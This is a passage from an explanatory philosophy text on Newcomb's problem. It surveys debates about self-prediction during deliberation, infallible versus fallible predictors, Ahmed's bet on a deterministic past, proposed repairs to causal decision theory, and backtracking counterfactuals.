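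This account explains why the agent can reasonably treat both options as open, but it does not show that both are open in any deeper sense. A man who doesn't know that his door is locked may deliberate about going out, even though he can't leave. The account therefore also needs the compatibilist's fourth step. The man would fail if he decided to go out, whereas the agent would succeed if she decided to take both boxes.

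### May she estimate what she will do?

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent who can't be certain of her choice can still think she will probably take one box. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think such estimates have no place in deliberation, while James Joyce and Alan Hájek think they do no harm and may be useful.

Spohn points out that when people ask "what shall I do?", they consider their aims, the facts, and what each act would lead to, but not how likely they are to perform each act. If they start to consider that, they have turned from deciding to observing themselves. He infers that someone who is deliberating must treat her own acts as if they had no causes. An observer may draw a causal diagram with arrows running from the agent's brain state to her choice. The agent's own diagram omits those arrows but is otherwise the same. Both diagrams are consistent with determinism,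 because the agent's diagram only leaves out what plays no part in her deliberation.

In Newcomb's problem the missing arrow matters a good deal. With a brain scan, for example, the only link between the choice and the money runs through the brain state behind them both. If the agent leaves out the arrow from that state to her choice, nothing connects the choice with the money, and taking both boxes looks better. (Spohn himself later defended one-boxing on other grounds.)

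Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers an agent who prefers to take both boxes and is offered a bet that pays $100 if she does. She chooses the boxes and the bet together, so she can buy the bet and make sure that she wins it. She makes money at any price below $100 and loses nothing at $100. Many theorists take a person's probability for an event to be the largest share of the prize that she would pay for such a bet. On that view, her probability of taking both boxes is 100%. She is certain that she will take both, so one-boxing is no longer an option for her. In every decision, once she preferred one option, the others would no longer be options, and no principle of rational choice could ever rule anything out. Levi concludes that she should not have probabilities for her own acts.

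Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* examines these arguments critically. In a passage that Levi quotes, Rabinowicz objects that an agent with any doubt about whether she will carry out the act should be wary of paying for the bet, because if she pays $99 and then changes her mind about the boxes, she loses the $99. Levi answers that a person with such doubts does not regard the act as under her control, and so isn't deliberating about it.

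Even if Levi is right about that, the bet is a poor way to measure belief. Buying it gives the agent a new reason to take both boxes, and the price she would pay depends as much on her control over the outcome as on her forecast of it. One could just as easily conclude that bets can't measure this belief as that it doesn't exist. Levi accepts that his argument depends on equating belief with willingness to bet. He allows that an agent could assign probabilities to her own acts while deliberating, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon".

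Are they useless? The formula for CDT suggests otherwise. Let a be the agent's probability that she will take one box, and let the predictor be right 99% of the time. Her probability that the million is in the box is then

p = 0.99 × a + 0.01 × (1 − a).

| Her probability of taking one box (a) | Probability that the million is there (p) | One box scores | Both boxes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.2% | $892,000 | $893,000 |
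| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 10% | 10.8% | $108,000 | $109,000 |
| 0% | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The estimate changes how much she expects to win, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead on every line of the table. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which an agent keeps revising such estimates as she deliberates. She calculates which act looks better, becomes more likely to perform it, treats this as evidence about the world, and recalculates. She stops when she is certain of one act or her probabilities no longer change. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT would move down the table, becoming surer of two-boxing and expecting to win less with each round.

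In other problems, the estimates can change the advice. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, a man believes Death will be waiting in whichever of two cities he goes to. The more he leans toward one city, the better the other looks.

Joyce thinks it is harmless for agents to assign probabilities to their own acts. One worry is that these probabilities would license bad reasoning such as "I will probably take one box, so I should". *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) quotes Joyce's reply that they "wash out" of the calculation under both EDT and CDT, because the formulas use the probability of each state on the supposition that the agent performs the act. This is true of EDT, where the only probability in the scores for Newcomb's problem is the 99%. It is not quite true of CDT. As the table shows, the agent's estimate of what they will do affects both CDT scores and cancels only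 when one is subtracted from the other.

Askell has a different objection, based on a rebel called Bob who, like Scriven's agents, enjoys defying predictions. Suppose Bob is also very good at predicting himself. If he estimates that he will probably stay in tonight, he has a good reason to go out. But the estimate stops being accurate as soon as he acts on it, so he must either predict himself badly or fail to rebel.

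In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rebuts a wider range of arguments against such estimates and suggests several uses for them. Joyce goes further and treats a decision as a kind of self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. Fernandes replies that this view relies on an unexplained ability to believe things at will.

None of this settles how many boxes to take. The compatibilist doesn't need Levi's conclusion, because it is enough that the agent isn't certain of her choice until she makes it. Neal allows her to notice an initial inclination toward taking one box and keep deliberating, provided that knowing about the inclination gives her no reason to revise her estimate of the predictor's accuracy for either choice.

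### Are one-boxers and two-boxers playing different games?

Whether the agent is free may depend on what she is free to set. Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what she is free to set, and that the whole paradox comes from confusing their two answers. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist.

Let y be the agent's choice and g the predictor's guess. Probability theory allows two ways of writing the chance that a particular choice and a particular guess occur together:

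P(y, g) = P(g given y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y given g) × P(g)

Both equations are always true. The disagreement is over who controls which part.

| | Fearful | Realist |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent sets** | P(y), how likely she is to take one box or both | P(y given g), which she makes the same for either guess |
| **The predictor sets** | P(g given y), its accuracy for each choice | P(g), how likely it is to guess one box or both |
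| **Best choice** | One box | Both boxes |

In Fearful's game, the agent can't affect the predictor's accuracy. If it is 99%, she can expect $11,000 from taking two boxes and $990,000 from taking one. Her expected winnings rise with the probability that she takes one box, so she should take one for certain. In Realist's game, she can't affect how likely the million is to be there, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whether it is there or not, so she should take both. Each game has one correct answer, and in each the agent maximises her expected winnings.

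Wolpert and Benford then prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α, which is more than one half, for either choice. Suppose also that the agent takes both boxes with probability z and one box with probability 1 − z, and that neither is zero. Realist needs her choice to be independent of the guess, so the odds of her taking both boxes must be the same after either guess:

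αz / (1 − α)(1 − z) = (1 − α)z / α(1 − z)

The z terms cancel, leaving α² = (1 − α)². This holds only if α is one half, meaning the predictor is guessing at random. So if the agent might do either thing and the predictor has any skill, the choice can't be independent of the guess. The proof works for a predictor that is right 51% of the time as well as for a perfect one, and Wolpert and Benford call perfect accuracy a "red herring".

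Realist is the no-choice view's free agent, who can always depart from what the predictor saw. The proof confirms that such an agent can't face a skilled predictor, but most two-boxers don't claim that kind of independence. Neal objects that Realist's game removes the problem's defining feature, which is that the predictor has some skill. A follower of CDT can agree that choices and guesses match 99% of the time, because the same brain state leads to both, and still hold that changing her choice from outside would not change the guess. These claims are consistent because the first is about what an observer would find in a long run of cases and the second is about causes.

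Wolpert and Benford count it as an advantage that their analysis needs no account of causality or free will, and they note that their mathematics contains no time variable. The mathematics would be the same if the "predictor" watched the agent choose and then filled the box. The published version, *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox* (Wolpert and Benford 2013), keeps this result. But even a two-boxer would take one box if the predictor waited until she had chosen before filling it, like the one Bostrom describes. An analysis that treats the two cases alike leaves out the fact on which her argument rests, that the box has already been filled when she chooses.

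They also decline to say which game the agent is in, since they think Newcomb's question leaves this open and so "is not properly posed". In the story, though, the predictor is skilled and acts first, and an agent who accepts both facts still has to decide whether to be guided by how well her choice matches the guess or by what it can cause.

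## Does it matter whether a wrong prediction is impossible or only unlikely?

Many people find it hard to accept Wolpert and Benford's view that perfect accuracy is irrelevant. Someone who would take both boxes against a predictor that is right 99% of the time may still feel that it would be foolish to do so against one that cannot be wrong.

### What changes in the payoff table

An infallible predictor removes two of the four outcomes.

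| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | Impossible |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | Impossible | $1,000 |

The agent can leave with $1,000,000 or with $1,000, and she knows which choice leads to which sum, so the case for one box no longer depends on probabilities.

When a wrong prediction is impossible, nobody can leave with $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, or with nothing by taking only one. The dominance argument still compares the outcomes within each column as if all four were possible, so each comparison is between an outcome that can happen and one that can't.

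Two-boxers can reply that people compare what happened with what didn't all the time. A driver stuck in traffic may rightly think that the other road would have been quicker, although she didn't take it. The difference is that the driver could have taken the other road and arrived early, whereas the agent knows beforehand that no choice of hers will end with $1,001,000. (Whether she "would have got" that sum by taking both boxes depends on how one judges backtracking counterfactuals.)

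The formulas for EDT and CDT don't treat 100% accuracy as a special case. Under EDT, the expected payoff of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by $959,000 when the predictor is right 98% of the time, $979,000 at 99%, and $999,000 at 100%, so each of the last two percentage points adds $20,000. Under CDT, two-boxing is still ahead by $1,000 at 100%. An agent who switches from two-boxing to one-boxing only when accuracy reaches 100% is following neither theory.

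Nozick, who favoured two boxes in his 1969 essay, observed that someone who knows the prediction is correct will naturally take one box. He asked whether a two-boxer like himself really wanted to say that he would take one box if the predictor never erred, but both if it erred once in 20 billion cases. He also asked how certainty, if it does make the difference, takes away the force of the dominance argument, but he answered neither question.

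Others took up the case separately, including Hubin and Ross in *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (1985) and Jordan Howard Sobel, who wrote about infallible predictors in 1988. Sobel thought the agent's beliefs contradict each other. She regards the predictor as infallible, but to regard herself as free she must think that a false prediction is possible. On this view she faces no real decision, so following CDT can't lead her to make a bad one.

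Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, answer that Sobel's reasoning would rule out far too many decisions. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature already imply everything anyone will do, so every choice is like one that an infallible predictor has foreseen. Someone who believes in determinism but still sees a point in deliberating about ordinary choices, such as what to have for lunch, can't use Sobel's argument to dismiss the case of the infallible predictor.

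### Is the difference an illusion?

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor differently from a fallible one, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. By "infallible" he means that the predictor is certainly correct on this occasion.

Sandgren and Williamson describe an argument of his for the first claim. One can think of any fallible predictor as a lottery between two others, one certain to be right and one certain to be wrong. A predictor with 99% accuracy gives the agent a 99% chance of facing the first and a 1% chance of facing the second. Suppose she would take one box against a predictor that is certain to be right, because that leaves her $999,000 better off. Against one that is certain to be wrong she should take both, which leaves her $1,001,000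 better off. Weighing the two by their chances gives one-boxing a lead of

0.99 × $999,000 − 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $979,000,

which is exactly EDT's figure. Once she concedes the infallible case, the same sum commits her to one-boxing against any predictor above the 50.05% threshold.

The argument depends on how one draws the table. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) sets out the version that Ahmed needs, with columns for whether the prediction is correct:

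| | Predictor is correct | Predictor is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row is better in both columns, so the dominance argument doesn't apply. But Sandgren and Williamson object that a causal theorist can't use these columns. Her columns must describe how outcomes depend on the agent's acts, and "the predictor is correct" doesn't do that. Suppose the box is full. The agent then makes the prediction correct by taking one box and mistaken by taking both. She can't causally influence the prediction, but whether it is correct is entirely up to her, so she shouldn't treat its correctness as a fixed background fact.

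This is a good reply at 99%. It is weaker at 100% if error is really impossible, because the agent then can't make the prediction wrong, and the prediction's correctness starts to look like the kind of fixed fact that a causal theorist should take for granted.

Ahmed's second claim concerns the certainty effect, which Ahmed also discusses in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. People give too much weight to the step from nearly certain to certain. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to this in 1953 with choices of the following kind. Many people would rather have 10 million for sure than a 99% chance of 50 million. Now divide both chances by a hundred, so that the choice is between a 1% chance of 10 million and a 0.99% chance of 50 million. People who took the sure sum now tend to go for the 50 million. No fixed values for the two prizes can justify both choices. If u is the value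 of a prize, the first choice requires

u(10 million) > 0.99 × u(50 million),

and the second requires the opposite, since dividing both sides by a hundred changes nothing.

If this bias explains why people treat the infallible predictor differently, that alone shows only that nobody should take both boxes at 99% and one at 100%. One-boxers and two-boxers can both use this result. A one-boxer can start from the infallible predictor, where her answer looks obvious, and conclude that people should take one box at 99% too. *Two-boxing is irrational*, which defends one-boxing, describes its predictor as "(nearly) infallible" and treats infallible and nearly infallible predictors alike. A two-boxer can start from the fallible predictor, where she finds the dominance argument convincing, and conclude that people should take both boxes at 100% too. She will say that anyone who disagrees is giving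 certainty too much weight.

The way this bias works slightly supports the one-boxer. In Allais's example, people choose between a sure prize and a risky one. With an infallible predictor, both options are sure things, and nobody needs a bias to prefer a sure million to a sure thousand. The bias is more relevant when the predictor is 99% accurate, because taking both boxes guarantees at least $1,000 and taking one might yield nothing. A person who overvalues guarantees would be drawn to two boxes there, and would lose that reason once one-boxing became safe as well. But this can't be the whole explanation of two-boxing, since philosophers who take both boxes mostly do so because they think the contents are already fixed, not because they fear getting nothing.

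### What people choose

Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes Nozick's report that his friends and students divided almost evenly, with many on each side thinking the other half silly. It also mentions that Isaac Asimov, who wrote to Gardner, took both boxes to assert his free will and snub the predictor, whom he identified with God. If the predictor was God, he would have foreseen this choice and left the opaque box empty.

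In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave students a version of the problem. They said that a computer program had studied each student's earlier choices in the session, predicted the last one, and filled or emptied a box accordingly. The students understood that the program had a good record but sometimes made mistakes, and most of them took only that box. So one-boxing can be popular even when people know the predictor is fallible.

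To find out whether certainty would have made it more popular, an experimenter would have to offer the same boxes to comparable groups, telling one that the predictor is right 98% of the time, another 99%, and another 100%. If choices differed much more between the last two groups than between the first two, that would be evidence of a certainty effect and would support Ahmed's diagnosis, but it wouldn't show which group had chosen well.

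### Betting on the past

Certainty can also come from determinism. Ahmed's bet "Betting on the Past" relies on determinism instead of a predictor, and it seems to count against CDT much more than Newcomb's problem does. In the version in Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, an agent who is certain that determinism is true chooses whether to raise her arm. Let P be the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that she will keep her arm down. Either act counts as a bet on P.

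| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **She raises her arm** | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| **She keeps it down** | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

If she keeps her arm down, the past and the laws guaranteed that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, they guaranteed that she would raise it, so P is false and she loses $1. She can work this out before she moves, and keeping her arm down seems plainly right.

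CDT disagrees. P is about yesterday and the laws of nature, and she can't influence either. Its probability p is therefore the same whatever she does:

- U(raise) = p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1 = $11p − $1
- U(keep down) = p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 = $11p − $10

Raising her arm scores $9 more for every value of p, because p cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. So under CDT she should choose a certain loss over a certain gain, however confident she is in P.

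The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. Raising the arm, like taking both boxes, is better in each column, but each comparison includes an outcome that can't occur. No one can win the $10, just as no one can get the $1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem. Kment likens raising the arm to betting that one is not making that very bet.

Two-boxers usually explain their poor results by saying that the predictor rewards irrational people. They can't say that here, because nobody has examined the agent or set money aside for people of a certain kind. She loses her dollar because she bet on something that her act shows to be false.

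### Can CDT refuse the case?

A committed causal theorist could accept the verdict and raise her arm. James Joyce has a subtler defence, which Sandgren and Williamson discuss. He thinks that whether someone faces a decision depends on how she frames her situation. When she wonders whether to carry an umbrella, the relevant circumstances are rain and no rain, and both leave her free to carry it or not. In Ahmed's bet, the payoffs depend on a proposition that settles her act, so she can't frame the problem without including that proposition. On his view, she can then only discover what she will do, and decision theory provides no advice about that.

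Sandgren and Williamson see no reason why caring about determinism should turn a choice into a mere discovery. They also describe a case that Joyce's defence doesn't cover, in which an agent has three options and each possible past rules out exactly one.

| | Past rules out A | Past rules out B | Past rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| **Option B** | $10 | $0 | $10 |
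| **Option C** | $10 | $10 | $0 |

Whichever past is actual, two options remain, so she has a real choice even by Joyce's standards and needs advice about it. If she takes A, she gets nothing, because the $100 is payable only when A is impossible. If she takes B or C, she gets $10 for certain. Yet if she gives each past a probability of one third, CDT values A at about $33 and the others at less than $7 each, so following CDT would wrongly lead her to take A.

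In a 2010 blog post, Alexander Pruss draws a more drastic conclusion. He imagines an adviser who knows everything except what the agent will choose and what her choice will cause, and who wants only what is good for her. The best choice is the one this adviser would be happiest to hear about. But if determinism is true, the adviser's knowledge rules out all but one option, and it makes no sense to ask how good the impossible ones would be. Pruss infers that CDT works only for agents who disbelieve determinism. He adds that if people can choose rationally without being wrong about the basic structure of reality, determinism must be false. Someone who finds that last step too quick could try to repair CDT instead.

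### Ignoring what would break a law

Sandgren and Williamson keep CDT's formula but apply it to fewer outcomes. Their "selective" theory has three steps:

1. Cross out every combination of act and circumstances that would involve breaking a law of nature.
2. For each act, take the circumstances that remain and scale their probabilities up so that they add to 100%.
3. Choose the act with the highest expected value, using the causal formula.

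They illustrate it with Simone, who is offered a bet on a proposition H about the past. She is 99% sure that H is true. The bet wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses her $10 if H is false. She also knows that H and the laws of nature together imply that she won't bet. CDT initially values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But she can't win the car without breaking a law of nature, so the selective theory excludes that outcome. Only the $10 loss remains, so she should refuse. In Ahmed's bet, the same procedure leaves −$1 for raising the arm and $1 for keeping it down.

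Sandgren and Williamson deny that their theory is EDT under another name. They discard an outcome because trying to bring it about would be futile, given what the agent believes about the laws, not because her act is evidence against it. If she believes only that determinism is true and doesn't know which outcomes the laws exclude, she discards none, and the theory agrees with CDT. It therefore recommends taking both boxes in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem.

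With an infallible predictor, the recommendation depends on why the predictor can't be wrong. Suppose the predictor deduced the agent's choice from her brain state and the laws of nature, and she is certain that a mistaken prediction would break a law. She then ignores the two outcomes in which the prediction is wrong. That leaves one-boxing worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing worth $1,000, so she should take one box. But if she is certain of the prediction only because the predictor has never failed, a mistake wouldn't break any law. She then has to consider all four outcomes, and she should take both boxes. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether she should also ignore outcomes that an oracle or a foreordaining God has ruled out.

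What if she is only 99% sure that an outcome would break a law? Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1984 to theories that treat a certain prediction differently from one that falls short of certainty by a tiny amount, and the same worry arises here. Sandgren and Williamson consider three policies:

- She could ignore an outcome only if she is certain that it would break a law. A small doubt would then restore it in full, which they defend on the ground that losing certainty can turn something impossible into something possible.
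- She could ignore it once her confidence passes some threshold, though it is hard to say why 99% should be enough and 98.99% too little.
- She could ignore it if she knows that it would break a law, even without being certain.

They don't choose between these policies. The first is the most vulnerable to Ahmed's charge, because a tiny doubt can reverse its advice. But it doesn't overvalue a guaranteed prize the way people do in Allais's example. It rests on a claim about which outcomes are worth trying for, and we have to judge that claim separately.

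### Assuming that the act is possible

Kment thinks that excluding impossible outcomes isn't enough, and adds a coin to Ahmed's bet to show why. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads, and the agent doesn't know how it landed. Raising her arm is now a bet that P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down is a bet that P is true and the coin landed tails. Either bet pays $1 if she wins and nothing if she loses.

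If she raises her arm, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If she keeps it down, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance, and she should therefore keep it down. But she can win or lose with either act without breaking any law, so on Kment's reading Sandgren and Williamson's theory excludes neither result. It then agrees with CDT that she should raise her arm, since CDT values raising it at 0.6p + 0.4 dollars and keeping it down at 0.6p. The chance that P is true still counts in favour of raising her arm, although she could never win by raising it while P is true.

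Kment's own rule is to judge each act on the assumption that it is compatible with everything the agent's choice doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. To judge raising her arm, the agent supposes that the past and the laws allow it. In a deterministic world, she must then suppose that P is false, so she leaves the $10 prize out of the calculation. To judge keeping her arm down, she supposes that the past and the laws allow that, and so that P is true. The rule also answers Pruss's worry. If the value of an impossible act is undefined, the agent should estimate how good the act would be on the assumption that it has a value.

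Kment's rule gives the same scores as EDT when the agent is certain that the past and the laws settle her act, the same scores as CDT when she is certain that they leave both acts open, and a weighted average of the two when she is unsure. The predictor's accuracy doesn't determine whether the rule agrees with EDT or CDT. Under the rule, an agent in Newcomb's problem who is certain of determinism should take one box even if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, while an agent who is certain that her choice is open should take both, even if she is also sure that the predictor happens to be right.

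| What the agent is certain of | EDT | CDT | Sandgren and Williamson | Kment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The past and the laws settle her choice, and a wrong prediction would break a law | One box | Both | One box | One box |
| The past and the laws settle her choice, but the predictor is right only 99% of the time | One box | Both | Both | One box |
| Her choice is open, but the predictor happens to be right | One box | Both | Both | Both |
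| Her choice is open, and the predictor is right 99% of the time | One box | Both | Both | Both |

The first row is the only one in which both repairs depart from CDT. Neither repair gives the agent any causal influence over the prediction. She takes one box because she disregards outcomes she knows she can't reach.

Kment's rule faces a version of Seidenfeld's objection. Suppose that the agent thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that the past leaves both of her acts possible but gives one of them a 99.99% chance. Kment's rule values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. Raising that chance closer to 100% doesn't change these values. But if she becomes certain that the past settles her act, the value of one-boxing jumps to $990,000 and the value of two-boxing drops to $11,000. Kment replies that there is a good reason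 for this change. If both acts are possible anyway, supposing that one-boxing is possible gives her no information about the box. If only one act is possible, the same supposition implies that she will take one box, and so that the box is very probably full.

The jump is also less dramatic for someone who is unsure about determinism. Let d be the probability she gives to the claim that the past and the laws settle her choice, and suppose that she is equally inclined to either act and that the other figures stay the same. When she judges an act, she discards the half of the deterministic possibilities in which the past rules it out. The weight that remains on determinism is

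w = (d/2) / (1 − d/2),

and the two scores are

- U(one box) = w × $990,000 + (1 − w) × $500,000
- U(both boxes) = w × $11,000 + (1 − w) × $501,000

Under Kment's rule, one-boxing scores higher when w is greater than 1/980, which means that d, her confidence in determinism, is greater than about 0.2%. The scores change smoothly as that confidence grows. Two-boxing scores higher only if she is almost certain that determinism is false.

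This also affects cases outside Newcomb's problem, such as Nozick's would-be academic, who took up baseball because of a gene he might carry. If he is certain of determinism, Kment's rule scores his options just as EDT does, so it recommends baseball whenever EDT does. EDT's defenders can use the tickle defence here, and Kment would need it too. A determinist who finds the baseball player's reasoning absurd, and doesn't think self-knowledge always removes the problem, has a reason to prefer Sandgren and Williamson's narrower repair, even though it gets the bet with the coin wrong.

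## Can choosing now make a difference to a prediction already made?

Kment's rule and the selective theory change how the agent weighs her options, but neither implies that she can affect the past. Many causal theorists think CDT needs no revision. They hold that the contents of the box are already settled and that the agent should decide on the basis that neither choice will change them.

### The fixed past

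Gibbard and Harper gave this answer its best-known form in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They hold that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know how much she would get by taking both boxes, but she knows it would be $1,000 more than she would get by taking one, and they think this makes two-boxing rational. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis says of two-boxers like himself that whether or not the million awaits them, "we have no choice between taking it and leaving it".

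The claim that the past is fixed can mean two things here. It can mean that nothing anyone does today causes anything that happened yesterday, which most one-boxers accept. It can also mean that an agent asking what would happen if she took one box should assume that yesterday would still have been exactly as it was. Gibbard and Harper's argument also needs this second claim, which is about how to understand counterfactuals (statements about what would happen if something were the case).

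On Lewis's theory, "if she had taken one box, she would have got nothing" is true if she gets nothing in the possible world most like ours in which she takes one box. To find that world, we normally keep history as it was until just before the choice. Then we suppose a small "miracle", a local breach of the laws of nature, perhaps a few neurons firing differently, that leads her to take one box. After that the laws operate as usual. The predictor finished its work before the miracle, so the prediction and the contents of the box stay the same.

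People sometimes suppose a change in the present and infer a change in the past. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. He went to bed at midnight and got up at 8. He can truly say that if he had got up at 6, he would have gone to bed at 10, although getting up earlier doesn't cause an earlier bedtime. Such a statement is called a backtracking counterfactual. Lewis accepted that these statements can be true in special contexts, which people often mark with special grammar ("he would have had to go to bed at 10"), but he thought that without such a context we hold the past fixed.

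Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, offers a backtracking reading of the agent's choice. On this reading, if she had chosen differently, the predictor would have foreseen it. Horgan gives more weight to the predictor's being right than to an exact match with past facts when deciding which possible world is most like ours.

### One choice under both readings

Suppose a woman took both boxes, found the opaque one empty, and went home with $1,000. What would she have got by taking one?

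| | Standard reading | Backtracking reading |
|---|---|---|
| **What stays the same** | The past, including the prediction | The predictor's success |
| **What is different** | A few neurons, just before she chooses | Her earlier state, and so the prediction |
| **What she would have got** | $0 | $1,000,000 |

On the standard reading, Stalnaker's formula for CDT puts two-boxing $1,000 ahead. On the backtracking reading, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the probability that the million would be there is 99% if she takes one box and 1% if she takes both. The same formula then yields $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, which are EDT's figures. So a person can choose the act that would have the best results and still take one box. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, concludes that those who follow Gibbard and Harper must either accept a theory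 much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop defining CDT by counterfactuals.

The backtracking reading doesn't require backward causation. *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, an online essay, points out that people construct counterfactual histories by altering the actual one, and argues that they may alter its earlier parts too. In the altered history, causes still come before their effects. The agent is first the kind of person who takes one box, the predictor then detects this and puts the million in the box, and finally she takes it.

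### What could decide between the readings?

English speakers use both readings of "would", so ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter. *Two-boxing is irrational* allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they need. But stipulating it only fixes what they mean by "would", and the agent wants to know why "would" in that sense should guide her choice.

Horgan uses the predictor's record to pose a dilemma, which Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) take up in *The philosopher's paradox*. Suppose a miracle makes a one-boxer take both boxes. If the prediction stays the same, it is now wrong, contrary to the stipulation that the predictor is reliable. If the prediction changes too, the box is empty, as the backtracker claims. The first half of the dilemma is unconvincing, because a predictor that is right 99% of the time is sometimes wrong and might well miss a miraculous last-second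 switch. A mistake in one imaginary case also doesn't change its actual record. The dilemma is more serious if the predictor can't be wrong, but a causal theorist who has already allowed one miracle may be willing to allow a false prediction as well.

The standard reading requires a small miracle, a violation of a law of nature. The backtracking reading keeps the laws but, in a deterministic world, may require a different history back to the beginning of the universe. Lewis preferred the small miracle. The online essay describes it as more natural to imagine a different past than to imagine someone who is set on one act until she magically performs another.

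Viger and colleagues make the related objection that the miracle would make the agent irrational. A rational person's beliefs, desires and choices fit together over time, and a committed one-boxer who suddenly took both boxes would be acting against her own psychological history. They compare a decision to a golf swing. A golfer who tries to spare an injured shoulder by stopping her swing after the strike will hit bad shots, even though the ball is already in the air when she stops, because the strike and the follow-through are parts of one movement.

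The comparison leaves out a difference in timing. A golfer who means to stop short has this plan before she hits the ball, and the plan spoils the stroke through ordinary causation. Newcomb's agent may have had no plan when the predictor examined her, since she hadn't heard of the boxes. Viger and colleagues can reply that she already had the general character that led to both the prediction and the choice. Causal theorists agree but still see no reason to leave the $1,000.

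A defender of backtracking also has to explain when it is a good guide to action. Nozick's would-be academic could say "if I became a scholar, S would probably turn out to have been my father", and on a backtracking reading this may be true. Yet it looks absurd for him to take up baseball on that account. Why should a reliable predictor license this sort of reasoning when a reliable gene doesn't? Horgan's rule gives priority to the predictor's success, but the rule needs a reason behind it. (Yudkowsky and Soares look for one in logical dependence.)

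The choice of boxes may not depend on which reading of the counterfactuals one accepts. John Martin Fischer argued that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and keep the dominance argument, because the actual past constrains what a free agent can do. She can grant that the million would have been there if she were going to take one box, and reply that she has to act given the actual past. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, calls the argument ingenious but thinks it fails. Spencer and Wells (2018), in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, use counterexamples to reject the causal dominance principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing, then defend two-boxing on other grounds.

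### A game built on backtracking

In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) apply the backtracking reading to games in which players take turns and can see earlier moves. In one of their examples, an exchange between Peter and Mary, Peter moves first and Mary gets a turn only if he cooperates.

| Peter | Mary | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviates | Has no turn | 0 | 0 |
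| Cooperates | Deviates | −1 | 2 |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 | 1 |

Game theorists usually solve such a game by backward induction, starting with the last move. If Mary gets a turn, she gets 2 by deviating and 1 by cooperating, so she will deviate. Peter foresees that he would therefore lose 1 by cooperating, so he deviates at once. Both get nothing, although both would have preferred the exchange.

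Fourny and colleagues instead look for an outcome that can survive both players' knowing it in advance:

1. Suppose both know that Peter will cooperate and Mary will deviate. Peter would then get −1, and he can guarantee himself 0 by deviating. He would do so, and the supposed outcome wouldn't happen. They cross it out.
2. Two outcomes remain. Peter gets 0 if he deviates and 1 if he cooperates, so he cooperates.
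3. Mary's only remaining option is to cooperate, and both get 1.

Mary herself uses backtracking when she reasons, "If I were to deviate, Peter would have foreseen it, and I would never have had this turn." Fourny and colleagues state that she has no causal influence on Peter's move. They prove that any finite game of this kind in which no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes has exactly one such solution, and that no other outcome would be better for every player.

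The proof shows what players will do if they reason in this way, but not whether they should. Mary's position is also harder than that of Newcomb's agent, because she has already seen Peter cooperate. If she has the slightest doubt about his powers of prediction, she should deviate even according to EDT, since her choice can't be evidence about a move she has watched, and deviating gets her 2 instead of 1. To reach the cooperative solution, she has to give up an available gain on the grounds that a player who would take it would not have been offered it.

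### Taking one box without claiming any influence

A follower of EDT doesn't need backtracking counterfactuals. Lewis notes that one-boxers are moved by indicative conditionals such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire". Such a conditional describes what the agent should expect on learning that she takes one box, and it can be true even if the standard counterfactual is false. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, describes a professor who never makes wrong predictions. Opening only the opaque box "would make you know you had got the million", and you could carry it to the bank without looking inside. As Leslie words it, your choice lets you know that the money is there, but it needn't have put the money there.

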